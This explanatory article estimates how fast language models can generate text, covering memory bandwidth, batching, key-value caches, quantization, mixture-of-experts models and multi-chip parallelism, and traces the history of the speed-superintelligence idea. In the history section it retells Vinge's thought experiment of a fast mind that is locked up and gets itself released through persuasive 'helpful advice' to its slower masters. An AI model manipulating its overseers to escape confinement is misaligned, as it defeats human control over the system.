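# How fast advanced AI systems can run: speed-ups from new chips and from more processors

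## What makes an AI system run faster

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on a language model, a program that reads text and continues it. Training determines what the model can do, but its speed depends mostly on hardware. The owner of a trained model can therefore speed it up without changing the model, by moving it to newer chips or using more of them. The size of the possible speed-up matters for forecasting how AI will affect research, industry or security, because a system with a good engineer's skill would have a very different effect if it finished a month of work overnight than if it worked at the engineer's pace.

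### How a model writes

A language model consists of layers of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion in 80 layers, and at two bytes per weight, each layer takes up about 1.75 gigabytes (Erdil 2025, *Inference economics of language models*).

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights and sends the result to the next layer. The program uses the last layer's output to pick one new token, adds it to the text, and starts another pass.

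Layer 40 cannot start until layer 39 has finished, and the pass for token 500 cannot start until token 499 exists, because token 499 is part of its input. Erdil counts four consecutive matrix multiplications (large blocks of multiply-and-add steps that make up most of the computation) in each layer of a standard model. An 80-layer model therefore performs 320 of them in sequence for every token, and 320,000 for a thousand-token answer.

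Reading is easier for a model than writing, because all the tokens of a question already exist and the model can process them side by side. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) bases its account of the field on this contrast between reading, called prefill, and writing, called decode. Reasoning models spend longer in the slower decode stage because they write many intermediate thoughts before the first word that the user sees. The one exception to token-by-token writing is the diffusion model, which drafts all its tokens in one step and then refines the draft over several rounds. This takes more arithmetic but avoids generating tokens one after another, and the limits on ordinary models do not carry over to diffusion models.

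### The parts of a chip

Most chips that run language models are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first developed for drawing images. How fast a model runs on a GPU depends on the chip's arithmetic units, which multiply and add; its memory, which holds the model's weights; and its links, which carry results to other chips.

In a worked example from *Hardware*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, reading a model's weights from memory takes much longer than doing the arithmetic. The example uses a small model with one billion weights, two gigabytes in all, on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer card. One token needs about two billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, which take the card's arithmetic units 12 microseconds. But the card must first read every weight from memory. Its memory bandwidth is about 0.9 trillion bytes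 per second in practice, so reading two gigabytes takes 2.2 milliseconds, some 180 times as long as the arithmetic. This limits the card to at most about 450 tokens per second in one stream and leaves its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

A GPU has very fast memory right beside its arithmetic units, but that memory holds only about a tenth of a gigabyte. The rest of the weights have to sit in separate memory chips, connected by wires that leave through the edge of the processor. Arithmetic units fill the processor's area, so doubling the side of a chip makes room for four times as many of them but only twice as many wires. Data rates also fall with distance. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU, reads its own memory at 8 terabytes per second, but reads data from other GPUs at 0.9 and from its host computer at 0.064.

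Besides having limited bandwidth, the links between chips add communication latency, a fixed delay each time chips exchange results, however little data they send. Ma and Patterson point out that older models mostly ran on one chip after training, whereas large language models need several, which exchange small messages very often. For such messages, latency matters more than bandwidth.

### Generation speed and throughput

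The card can use its idle arithmetic capacity to process many streams of text at once. Once it has fetched a weight, applying it to many streams takes almost the same time as applying it to one. Each stream is called a copy of the system, and the batch size is the number of copies that advance together by one token. With a batch size of 100 on the card above, the arithmetic takes 1.2 milliseconds, which is still less than the 2.2 milliseconds spent reading the weights. Each copy therefore still produces about 450 tokens per second, and the card produces 45,000 in total.

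The 450 figure is the generation speed, the number of tokens per second in one stream, where each token can be generated only after the one before it. The 45,000 figure is the throughput, the total number of tokens per second across all streams. Running more streams at once can raise throughput without making any one stream faster.

Generation speed and throughput are both measured in tokens per second, and a chip maker's headline figure may be either. Confusing them is probably the easiest way to get an estimate of AI speed wrong by a factor of a hundred. Only generation speed matters for how long one system takes to finish one long task. Throughput affects cost and how many copies can work at once.

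Larger batches take somewhat longer to process even before the arithmetic units are fully used. Each copy keeps a record of the text it has processed so far, called the key-value cache, which the chip must reread for every token. Copies can't share these caches, so each added copy gives the chip more to read. At long contexts the cache can be as large as the weights or larger, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The 45,000 figure above therefore holds only for short texts.

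### Newer chips or more of them

A newer chip with faster memory speeds up every copy of the model, with no change in how the work is organised. However, the model's owner has to wait for the chip and pay for it.

More processors are available immediately, and the owner can use them in two different ways. One is to split a single set of weights over several chips, which then form a serving group and compute each token jointly. With two chips, each reads half the weights, so the reading time halves. But the chips must pass results to one another several times in each layer, and each exchange adds communication latency. As the group grows, reading time falls but these delays increase, so in Erdil's model, adding chips beyond a certain group size makes the system slower, however much the owner is willing to spend.

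Alternatively, the owner can load a second full set of weights on the new chips and run more copies at the old speed. The hardware always allows this, but whether it helps depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Many copies suit work that divides into independent parts, though even then they must spend effort keeping each other informed. The post infers that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. That seems right for a given amount of thinking, but hardware that can run many copies can rarely run one copy that many times faster. For example, a card that can serve a hundred copies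 at 450 tokens per second cannot serve one copy at 45,000.

### What clock rate has to do with it

We can learn very little about how fast AI systems think by comparing the speeds of chips and synapses. The clock in a GPU ticks about a billion times a second, while a synapse in the brain typically fires between one and a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million or more. This ratio compares components and doesn't show that AI systems think millions of times faster than people. Bostrom's book also gives the ten-million figure, but only as a comparison of components.

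In his 2024 essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil argues against inferring an AI's speed from its processor's clock speed, because a single clock cycle does not correspond to any useful piece of work. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Such delays add up, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy takes at least 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers performs about 200 of these larger multiplications in sequence for each token, so each token takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million cycles, and the model generates 50 tokens per second.

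Fifty tokens per second is too low as a general ceiling because it is based on the assumption that the operator keeps the arithmetic units busy. An operator who wants more speed can let them idle. Erdil's later paper cites services that ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and the smaller Llama 3 8B at about 400, apparently on ordinary Nvidia chips. This correction doesn't change the argument about the clock. In the textbook's example, the RTX 4090's clock ticks 5.6 million times for each token, and a card with the same memory and double the clock rate would still write about 450 tokens per second.

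AI systems can get faster even though processor clocks have hardly sped up since 2002, when Intel sold a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Wider connections to memory and quicker links raise generation speed at a constant clock rate. Ma and Patterson even suggest a low clock speed for future chips that stack memory and logic on top of each other. Such chips are hard to cool, and generating text needs so little arithmetic that a slow clock barely slows it down.

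In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a commenter who works on chips for running AI models proposed a machine built for speed alone, with a separate multiplier for every weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, that would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one Nvidia H100, and the commenter estimated that it could think roughly a million times faster than a brain. Erdil objected that signals need time to cross so much silicon. A single chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second. Later layers would also have to wait for earlier ones. The commenter replied that designers would use thousands of separate chips with optical links, but granted that nobody would do it soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon.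 Nobody has built such a machine, so the physics remains unsettled. The commenter's point about the economics looks correct, so a realistic estimate should start from machines that people have a reason to buy.

### Where the idea came from

The thought that an artificial mind would speed up along with its hardware is decades older than language models. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing, which he took to halve every four years. Once machines can do the work of computer scientists, he argued, they join the community that makes computing cheaper, and the halving time itself shrinks. He put this in two equations:

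dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the community, human and artificial together, R is the rate of spending on machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and A is a constant, which Solomonoff chose so that x would double every four years if the community stayed the same size. More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same spending adds more artificial researchers. For any positive R, the solution reaches infinity in a finite time, which Solomonoff took as a sign that the equations stop being valid before that point.

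Solomonoff's equations describe growth in the total capacity that money can buy, not in the speed of a single machine, so the philosopher David Chalmers was reading him loosely when he later credited him with the argument for a "speed explosion" (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). In an afterthought to the article, Solomonoff did argue that one machine with the capacity of many people would achieve far more than the same number of separate people, because its parts could share everything in full detail, while people have to rely on talking.

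In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that led to release. Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone was the important thing, because a dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He also observed that a human-level mind could run on weak hardware if its makers accepted that it would be slow, but he thought it more likely that the software would come late, after hardware had well overtaken the brain. Later writers call the surplus a hardware overhang, which is the computing power that already exists when a system arrives, beyond what one copy needs.

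Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on the future of AI, argued that faster computers would speed up their own improvement, in a web page that he announced on 18 November 1996 (Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*). He reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are themselves programs, each doubling also speeds up their work, so the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. The economist Robin Hanson had responded to a version of this argument on a mailing list the day before (Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*). He objected that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed argument that the doubling time would follow the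 researchers' subjective time. The second objection is more damaging, since the argument fails if any part of chip development runs on calendar time. Yudkowsky's page later carried the label "obsolete", and Chalmers reports that by 2010 Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.

Bostrom gave the idea its present name, speed superintelligence, in *Superintelligence* (2014). The term means a system that can do what a human mind can do, only faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of one person's brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he describes an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain. It reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working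 day. These factors illustrate what great speed would mean, and Bostrom does not derive them there from any particular machine. Vinge gives no derivation for his factor of a million either.

### The questions to ask, in order

Turning the illustration into an estimate requires breaking the single factor into parts that can be measured or at least bounded. The order of the questions below matters because the answer to most of them feeds into the next one.

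1. How many tokens per second does one copy produce on one present-day chip?
2. How much faster does that copy run when several chips share its weights, and at what number of chips does the gain stop?
3. What will later generations of chips add by the date in question?
4. Would a chip designed only for generating text do better, and would the model fit on it?
5. How much time does the extra speed save on real work, some of which consists of waiting for tests, experiments or people? Human-equivalent speed, which is generation speed divided by a stated rate of human thought, enters here.
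6. How many copies can run at once on the available chips, and what do the additional copies gain?
7. What share of its computing power will the developer actually give to the new system?

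## Estimating the speed of one copy on one chip

A chip generating a token fetches the next weights from memory while it multiplies the last ones, so the slower of the two jobs sets the pace. Erdil puts this into a formula for the simplest case, in which the whole model fits on one chip and the texts are short:

time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the chip's arithmetic rate in operations per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, which doesn't depend on b because one reading serves every copy in the batch. The second term is the arithmetic time, with two operations per weight for each copy. On a chip that could not read and compute at the same time, the two times would add, and a token would take at most twice as long.

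### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, on an Nvidia H100. This data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second and an arithmetic rate of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Erdil assumes a rent of $2 an hour. For one copy:

reading: 70 GB / 3,300 GB per second = 21.2 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 70 billion × 1 / (2 × 10^15) = 0.07 milliseconds

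Reading the model's weights from memory takes 300 times as long as doing the arithmetic, so the reading time determines the speed, and the copy generates about 47 tokens per second. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost about $12.

Each further copy adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic and no reading, so the cost per token keeps falling until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two terms equal gives the batch size at which that happens:

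b* = p·C / (2·B) = 1 × 2 × 10^15 / (2 × 3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 300

This is the critical batch size, b*. N cancels out, so for models that use all their weights on every token, b* depends on the chip and the number format, not on the model's size. With 300 copies, the chip generates about 14,000 tokens per second in total, and a million tokens cost about 4 cents. With 600 copies, each token takes 42 milliseconds, so each copy runs at half the speed, but a million tokens still cost about 4 cents. Erdil therefore advises an operator with more requests than b* to load a second set of weights on another chip.

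The critical batch size is nearly the same as what hardware texts call the ridge point, the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a ridge point of 295 for the H100 at 16 bits, and the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* says generation for a single copy uses one or two operations per byte. Combining 8-bit weights with the chip's 16-bit arithmetic rate is an easy mistake, and it gives a critical batch size of 150 because the 16-bit rate is half the 8-bit rate.

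### Stored context

The 4-cent figure is out of reach on this chip, because a batch of 300 does not fit. The weights take up 70 of the 80 gigabytes, and the other 10 have to hold the key-value caches of all the copies. For each token of text so far, every layer keeps a list of numbers called a key, by which the model finds the token again, and a second list called a value, which holds the content to retrieve. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the number of bytes per token of context as

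2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A layer's heads are separate lookups that it makes in parallel. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For each token of context, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that takes 328 kilobytes per token, so ten gigabytes hold about 30,000 tokens. If 300 copies share that memory, each gets about 100 tokens, or about 75 words.

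Ten copies with 3,000 tokens each would be a more realistic load. The chip then reads all 80 gigabytes for every step, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each copy generates 41 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost about $1.35, over thirty times the ideal cost.

As this example implies, the reading term should also include the caches. If K is the size of one copy's cache, the term becomes (p·N + b·K) / B. This adds little for one copy with a short text. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026), which uses the same accounting, puts the cache at no more than 7% of memory traffic for a single copy with 8,000 tokens of context.

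For large batches the correction changes the result completely, because each copy has its own cache and the time spent reading it can't be shared across the batch. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one copy's arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds per token. Once the context passes about 700 tokens, reading that copy's cache takes longer than its arithmetic. Reading time then limits speed at every batch size, even on a chip with unlimited room for caches, so there is no critical batch size.

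Erdil works through a severe case, Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights and a cache of 360 kilobytes per token of context. At 100,000 tokens of context, each copy must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it generates. On H100s, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, whatever the batch size. With more than seven copies in a batch, the chips read more cache than weights, which total 244 gigabytes. If an estimate leaves out the cache, the error is easy to recognise in use because the system starts near the predicted speed and slows down as its text grows.

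The number of weights is a poor guide to the size of the cache. Two of the models Chen tested, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are about equally large, but the first stores 56 kilobytes per token and the second 128. Newer designs have cut the cache much further. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) a main cache of 890 bytes per token, about one four-hundredth of Mistral Large 2's. The cache is this small because several layers share it and its numbers are stored at 4 bits. At 100,000 tokens the main cache is 89 megabytes, which an H100 would read in 0.03 milliseconds. (Each layer also keeps a cache of fixed size for the most recent text.) For a 2026 model, it is therefore better to look up the actual figure and treat the Mistral case as an upper end.

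### What real chips achieve

Programs sustain less bandwidth than a chip's specification sheet lists. Erdil assumes 75% of peak bandwidth and 70% of peak arithmetic, which lowers the one-copy estimate from 47 to 35 tokens per second and raises its cost to about $16 per million tokens. The critical batch size barely changes because both rates fall by similar percentages.

Chen's measurements suggest that 75% can be much too high. Chen ran one copy at a time of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on four Nvidia GPUs. Chips with faster memory fell further short of the speed the formula predicts. Qwen-2.5-7B ran at 81% of the predicted speed on the L4, which has a memory bandwidth of 0.3 terabytes per second. On the H100 it ran at 27%, taking 14.8 milliseconds per token instead of the predicted 4 or so. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as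 fast.

Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead, the time the host computer takes to start each of the many small operations in a forward pass. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of operations once and replays it. This made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which is good evidence that launch overhead exists and matters more on fast chips, but weaker evidence that it explains the whole gap. The H100 still needed 11.8 milliseconds per token, so the replay removed less than a third of the excess time.

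Some of the rest probably comes from using general-purpose software. According to Dive into Deep Learning, an operation called from Python takes 10 to 100 microseconds of the host's time, of which the launch itself takes 1 to 5. Erdil assumes about 4 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, or 1.3 milliseconds per token for an 80-layer model, which is small compared with 28 milliseconds of reading. The overhead depends on the number of operations, not the number of bytes, so a large model loses a smaller share of its speed than a small one. For a large model in well-tuned software, 75% seems a fair assumption. For a small model in off-the-shelf software, an estimator should expect a third of the formula's speed or less. A sign of the problem is that moving to a faster chip brings little gain.

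### Lower precision

Developers usually train weights as 16-bit numbers and can round them to 8 or 4 bits afterwards, a step called quantization. This halves or quarters p in the formula, which shortens the reading time. Going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 gigabytes. Its maximum speed on the H100 rises from 47 to 94 tokens per second, and the space left for caches grows from 10 to 45 gigabytes, enough for 137,000 tokens of context.

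The arithmetic rate rises only if the chip can calculate in the narrower format. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so C stays at the 8-bit rate at best, and the critical batch size falls to about 150. The weights also shrink by a somewhat smaller factor than the bit count, partly because 4-bit formats store an extra scaling number for each small block of weights. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists a 31-billion-weight model at 64 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and 19.2 gigabytes with 4-bit weights, a factor of 3.3 rather than 4.

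Careful rounding loses little accuracy. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia reports that a 4-bit version of its Super model kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit version's accuracy over 36 benchmarks and had 2.43 times its throughput. The speed-up also depends on the software. Chen ran Qwen-2.5-7B on the L4 with three common 4-bit packages, which made it 1.05, 1.4 and 3.6 times as fast, when the smaller weights should have made it nearly four times as fast. The slowest package expands the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which uses up most of the time that the smaller weights save. Erdil's model also gives smaller gains when several chips share the weights, because communication latency then takes up part of each token's time. Its estimates for Llama 3 70B are 83 tokens per second at 16 bits, 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits.

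### Mixture-of-experts models

The estimates so far assume a dense model, in which every token uses every weight. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, whose developers publish the weights, are instead mixtures of experts. In each layer of these models, the part that holds most of the weights is divided into many blocks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token.

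Such a model has two sizes. The total size determines how much memory it needs. The active size, meaning the weights that one token uses, determines how much arithmetic each token takes and, for a single copy, how much data must be read from memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active. At one byte per weight, holding it takes two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Their memory delivers 1.2 terabytes per second, so reading the active weights takes 35 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 29 tokens per second. Reading all 816 billion weights at that rate would take two thirds of a second per token.

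Gemma 4 allows a cleaner comparison because the family includes a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size, and both fit on one H100. The mixture-of-experts model has 26 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active. The table applies the formula to the 70-billion example and to one copy of each Gemma model with a short text, using the Gemma Team's published weight sizes.

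| Model and precision | Weights held (GB) | Weights read per token (GB) | Tokens per second at peak bandwidth | At 75% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B dense, 8-bit | 70 | 70 | 47 | 35 |
| 70B dense, 4-bit | 35 | 35 | 94 | 71 |
| Gemma 4 31B dense, 16-bit | 64 | 64 | 52 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B dense, 4-bit | 19.2 | 19.2 | 172 | 129 |
| Gemma 4 26B mixture, 16-bit | 52 | 7.6 | 434 | 326 |
| Gemma 4 26B mixture, 4-bit | 16.2 | 2.8 | 1,179 | 884 |

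At 16 bits the mixture should run about eight times as fast as the dense model. The figures in the last two rows are the least reliable, because fixed overheads are no longer relatively small when reading takes only 1 or 2 milliseconds. In Chen's best H100 run, about 8 milliseconds per token were spent on something other than reading. With the same overhead, the 16-bit mixture would generate about 100 tokens per second instead of 434.

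Batching also works differently, because different copies need different experts. Suppose the model uses one expert in every s for a given token. If the choices are independent and evenly spread, Erdil calculates, a batch of b copies reads this share of the experts:

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For s = 16, one copy reads 6% of the experts, 16 copies read 64%, and 64 copies read 98%. Once the batch uses nearly every expert, the chip reads all 52 gigabytes of the 16-bit Gemma mixture at each step, and the ceiling on each copy's speed drops from 434 tokens per second to 63. Copies of a dense model don't slow each other down until the batch reaches the critical size, but copies of a mixture of experts do so from the start. The critical batch size is also much higher for a mixture, because the chip reads all the weights but uses only the active ones in each token's arithmetic. For this model it is about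 2,000, but memory runs out long before that, because the 28 gigabytes left over hold the caches of only about 100 copies with 32,000 tokens each.

Nvidia's tests of Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, show that even a well-tuned system can run far below the formula's estimate under a heavy load. On one GB200 GPU, 64 copies each generated about 90 tokens per second, and the chip's total output was 4,856 tokens per second. At 4 bits the weights take up about 60 gigabytes, so the chip, with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, could read them about 130 times a second. Nvidia also used speculative decoding, which yields several tokens per forward pass. If it yielded four, as in Nvidia's other tests, the chip made only about 22 passes per second, a sixth of what the weights alone would allow. The test simulated an agent with more than 50,000 tokens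 of context and new input at every turn, and processing these presumably took most of the remaining time. When Nvidia doubled the number of copies to 128, still well below any critical batch size that the formula would give, total output rose by only 18% and each copy slowed to 49 tokens per second.

### When the size is secret

The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish the models' sizes. The Gemma Team's list of leading models shows dashes instead of a number of weights for Claude Fable 5.

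If the system is already in service, you don't need its size to estimate its speed. It is better to time a long answer, starting after the first token to exclude the time spent processing the question. The formula is then needed only to work out how that speed would change with other hardware.

Open models give a range of speeds for a system that doesn't exist yet. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one model with 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active, and another with 1.6 trillion, 49 billion of them active. The other large open models on the Gemma Team's list have between 13 and 49 billion active weights. Neither DeepSeek model fits on a single H100, but a chip with the H100's bandwidth and enough memory would generate at most 254 tokens per second with the smaller one and 67 with the larger, at one byte per weight. The best closed model may well be bigger than any open one, so the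 range should extend to lower speeds.

An observed speed also allows a rough inference about size. Erdil found that the top speeds of commercial services for dense models fall roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion model and 56 for a 405-billion one, close to what the leading services on Nvidia chips achieved in 2024. Turned around, it reads

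N ≈ 8 billion × (400 / tokens per second)²

A service that runs at 100 tokens per second would then have about 128 billion weights. This estimate is easily thrown off because it depends on the square of the speed. If speculative decoding has doubled the speed, the inferred size is four times too small. If the operator runs large batches to save money, the inferred size is too large. Newer chips change the baseline for the calculation, and for a mixture of experts the result is a poor guide to the total size. The method can rule out a rumoured size that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it is too imprecise to distinguish between two sizes that differ by a factor of three.

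## Spreading one copy over more processors

At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds only 80, so the model needs two of these chips to run. The second chip also halves the time spent reading the weights. An operator who wants more speed can divide the weights among 8, 26, or 100 chips. The gain eventually stops, at a point that depends on how the chips share a forward pass.

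### Cutting a matrix into blocks

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by matrices of weights, one multiplication after another. Suppose an operator cuts a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns into four square blocks, 2,048 on a side, and stores one on each of four chips. Two chips receive the first half of the input vector, the other two receive the second half, and each chip multiplies its half by its block. Every number in the output is the sum of two partial results on different chips, so the chips must exchange and add these results before the next multiplication can begin. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce, and the whole method tensor parallelism.

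The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked through this case in 2022 for Nvidia's A100, with a batch size of 256. One chip takes about 25 microseconds to do the multiplication. With four chips, each takes about 6 microseconds to multiply its block. Sending the vectors takes 5 microseconds, but the chips can do this while they multiply, so four chips make the multiplication about four times as fast.

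An operator can also give each chip a different set of layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. This makes room for a model too big for one chip, but it doesn't speed up a copy, because each token still has to pass through the chips one after another. Estimating speed by adding up the memory bandwidth of all the chips therefore overestimates the speed of an eight-chip pipeline by a factor of eight.

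### Exchanging copies for speed

Steinhardt asked what happens when the operator keeps cutting the blocks smaller. Let m be the side of the block on one chip and b the batch size, with two bytes per number. For each matrix, a chip has to

send and receive 4·m·b bytes

read and write 2·m² + 4·m·b bytes of its own memory

perform 2·m²·b operations

The slowest of these jobs sets the time. If a block and a batch are just large enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy, dividing both m and b by k cuts the number of bytes by a factor of k² and the number of operations by a factor of k³. Moving the bytes is now the slowest job, so the multiplication is k² times as fast. The arithmetic units do 1/k³ of the work in 1/k² of the time, so their utilization falls by a factor of k.

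The smaller blocks need k² times as many chips to hold the model, and this larger group serves b/k copies. Before the change, the same chips could have held k² separate sets of weights and served k²·b copies. Each remaining copy therefore replaces k³ copies and runs k² times as fast. With k = 2, one copy at four times the speed replaces eight, and each token costs twice as much. With k = 10, one copy at a hundred times the speed replaces a thousand, and the chips' total output falls to a tenth.

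If this exchange rate held, anyone who owned enough chips to run many copies could run a few of them extremely fast. The exchange rate assumes that large matrix multiplications take up nearly all the time and run efficiently at large batch sizes. Steinhardt granted that this was partly false, because batching cannot reduce the time per sequence spent reading key-value caches. It also assumes that the bottleneck is always arithmetic, memory bandwidth or a single machine's network connection. His analysis leaves out the links between chips inside a machine, the routing of data across a large cluster and, most importantly, communication latency.

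He then estimated the time per multiplication at full utilization. When memory is the bottleneck, the best choice is m = b = 3C/B, where C is the arithmetic rate and B the memory bandwidth, and the time comes to

54·C² / B³

When the network is the bottleneck, the time is

8·C²·g / (W²·(B − W/√g))

where W is the network bandwidth of one machine and g the number of chips in it. For machines with eight A100s and a network bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, these formulas give 0.7 and 1.2 microseconds. Steinhardt raised the figure to 4 or 5 microseconds to allow for realistic utilization and about 1.5 microseconds of latency. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from Google's DeepMind, has 80 layers, and he counted two consecutive multiplications in each. The 160 multiplications take about 0.7 milliseconds, which would be some 1,400 tokens per second. A model of this width would have to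 be spread over 512 to 2,048 chips.

The estimate was too optimistic even if its formulas are accepted. A network bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second is five times that of the eight-chip B200 servers in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a benchmark report from May 2026. With the lower bandwidth, the second formula gives 21 microseconds per multiplication instead of 1.2. However small the blocks are, 160 multiplications with 1.5 microseconds of latency each take 0.24 milliseconds. The pass originally took 0.7 milliseconds, so no value of k could make it more than three times as fast.

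### Why more chips eventually slow a copy down

The latency isn't even constant, because it grows with the number of chips. Erdil built his correction to Steinhardt on this point. In a group of G chips arranged as a square grid of blocks, each all-reduce involves the chips in one row or column, about √G of them. If these chips are linked in a ring, the partial results travel round once for the chips to add them up and a second time to deliver the totals. That takes 2(√G − 1) hops, at about 1 microsecond per hop on Nvidia hardware. The time per token becomes

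2·L·r·t·(√G − 1) + max( p·N / (G·B) , 2·N·b / (G·C) )

Here L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges in each layer (four in a standard model, one for each consecutive multiplication), and t is the time per hop. The second part is the earlier single-chip formula divided by the number of chips. As G increases, the second part shrinks and the first grows.

For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, a single H100 with enough memory would take 42.4 milliseconds to read all the weights. The latency term is 0.64 milliseconds times (√G − 1). The table shows the results for a batch small enough that reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time per token, which determines the cost of a forward pass.

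| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Communication (ms) | Tokens per second | Chip time per pass (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 | 43 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | 45 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 | 52 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 | 73 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 111 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 211 | 237 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 | 618 |

Up to 8 chips, speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips, and the cost per pass hardly changes. Going from 8 chips to 26 makes the copy 1.5 times as fast and more than doubles the cost per pass. With 100 chips, the copy is barely faster than with 8, and each pass costs twelve times as much. At 512 chips, the low end of Steinhardt's range, communication alone would take 14 milliseconds per token, twenty times his estimate for the whole pass.

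Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the fastest group size:

G* = ( p·N / (L·r·t·B) )^(2/3)

For this model, the fastest group size is (42.4 / 0.32)^(2/3), or 26 chips. Using 16 or 50 chips instead loses only about a tenth of the speed. In practice, the chips also have to divide the matrices evenly, which usually rules out a number like 26.

At the best group size, the time per token is approximately

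3·(L·r·t)^(2/3) · (p·N/B)^(1/3)

The exponents imply that doubling the memory bandwidth makes the fastest possible copy only about 26% faster, though it would double the speed on a single chip. Halving the latency makes the copy almost 60% faster. Depth also limits speed more than width does, because a deeper model needs more exchanges. A shallow model can therefore write faster than a deep one with the same number of weights.

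### How well the formula matches real systems

The same calculation gives a top speed of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B on 11 H100s, 148 for GPT-3 on 42 chips and 86 for Google's PaLM-540B on 79. For GPT-4, whose design Erdil took from an unofficial account, it gives 56 tokens per second on 173 chips.

The formula also explains why the speed of dense models falls with the square root of their size, the rule used earlier to infer a model's size from its speed. The minimum time grows as the number of weights to the power 1/3 and the number of layers to the power 2/3. Developers also give larger models more layers, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights. The added layers therefore contribute another 1/6 to the exponent, for a total of 1/2.

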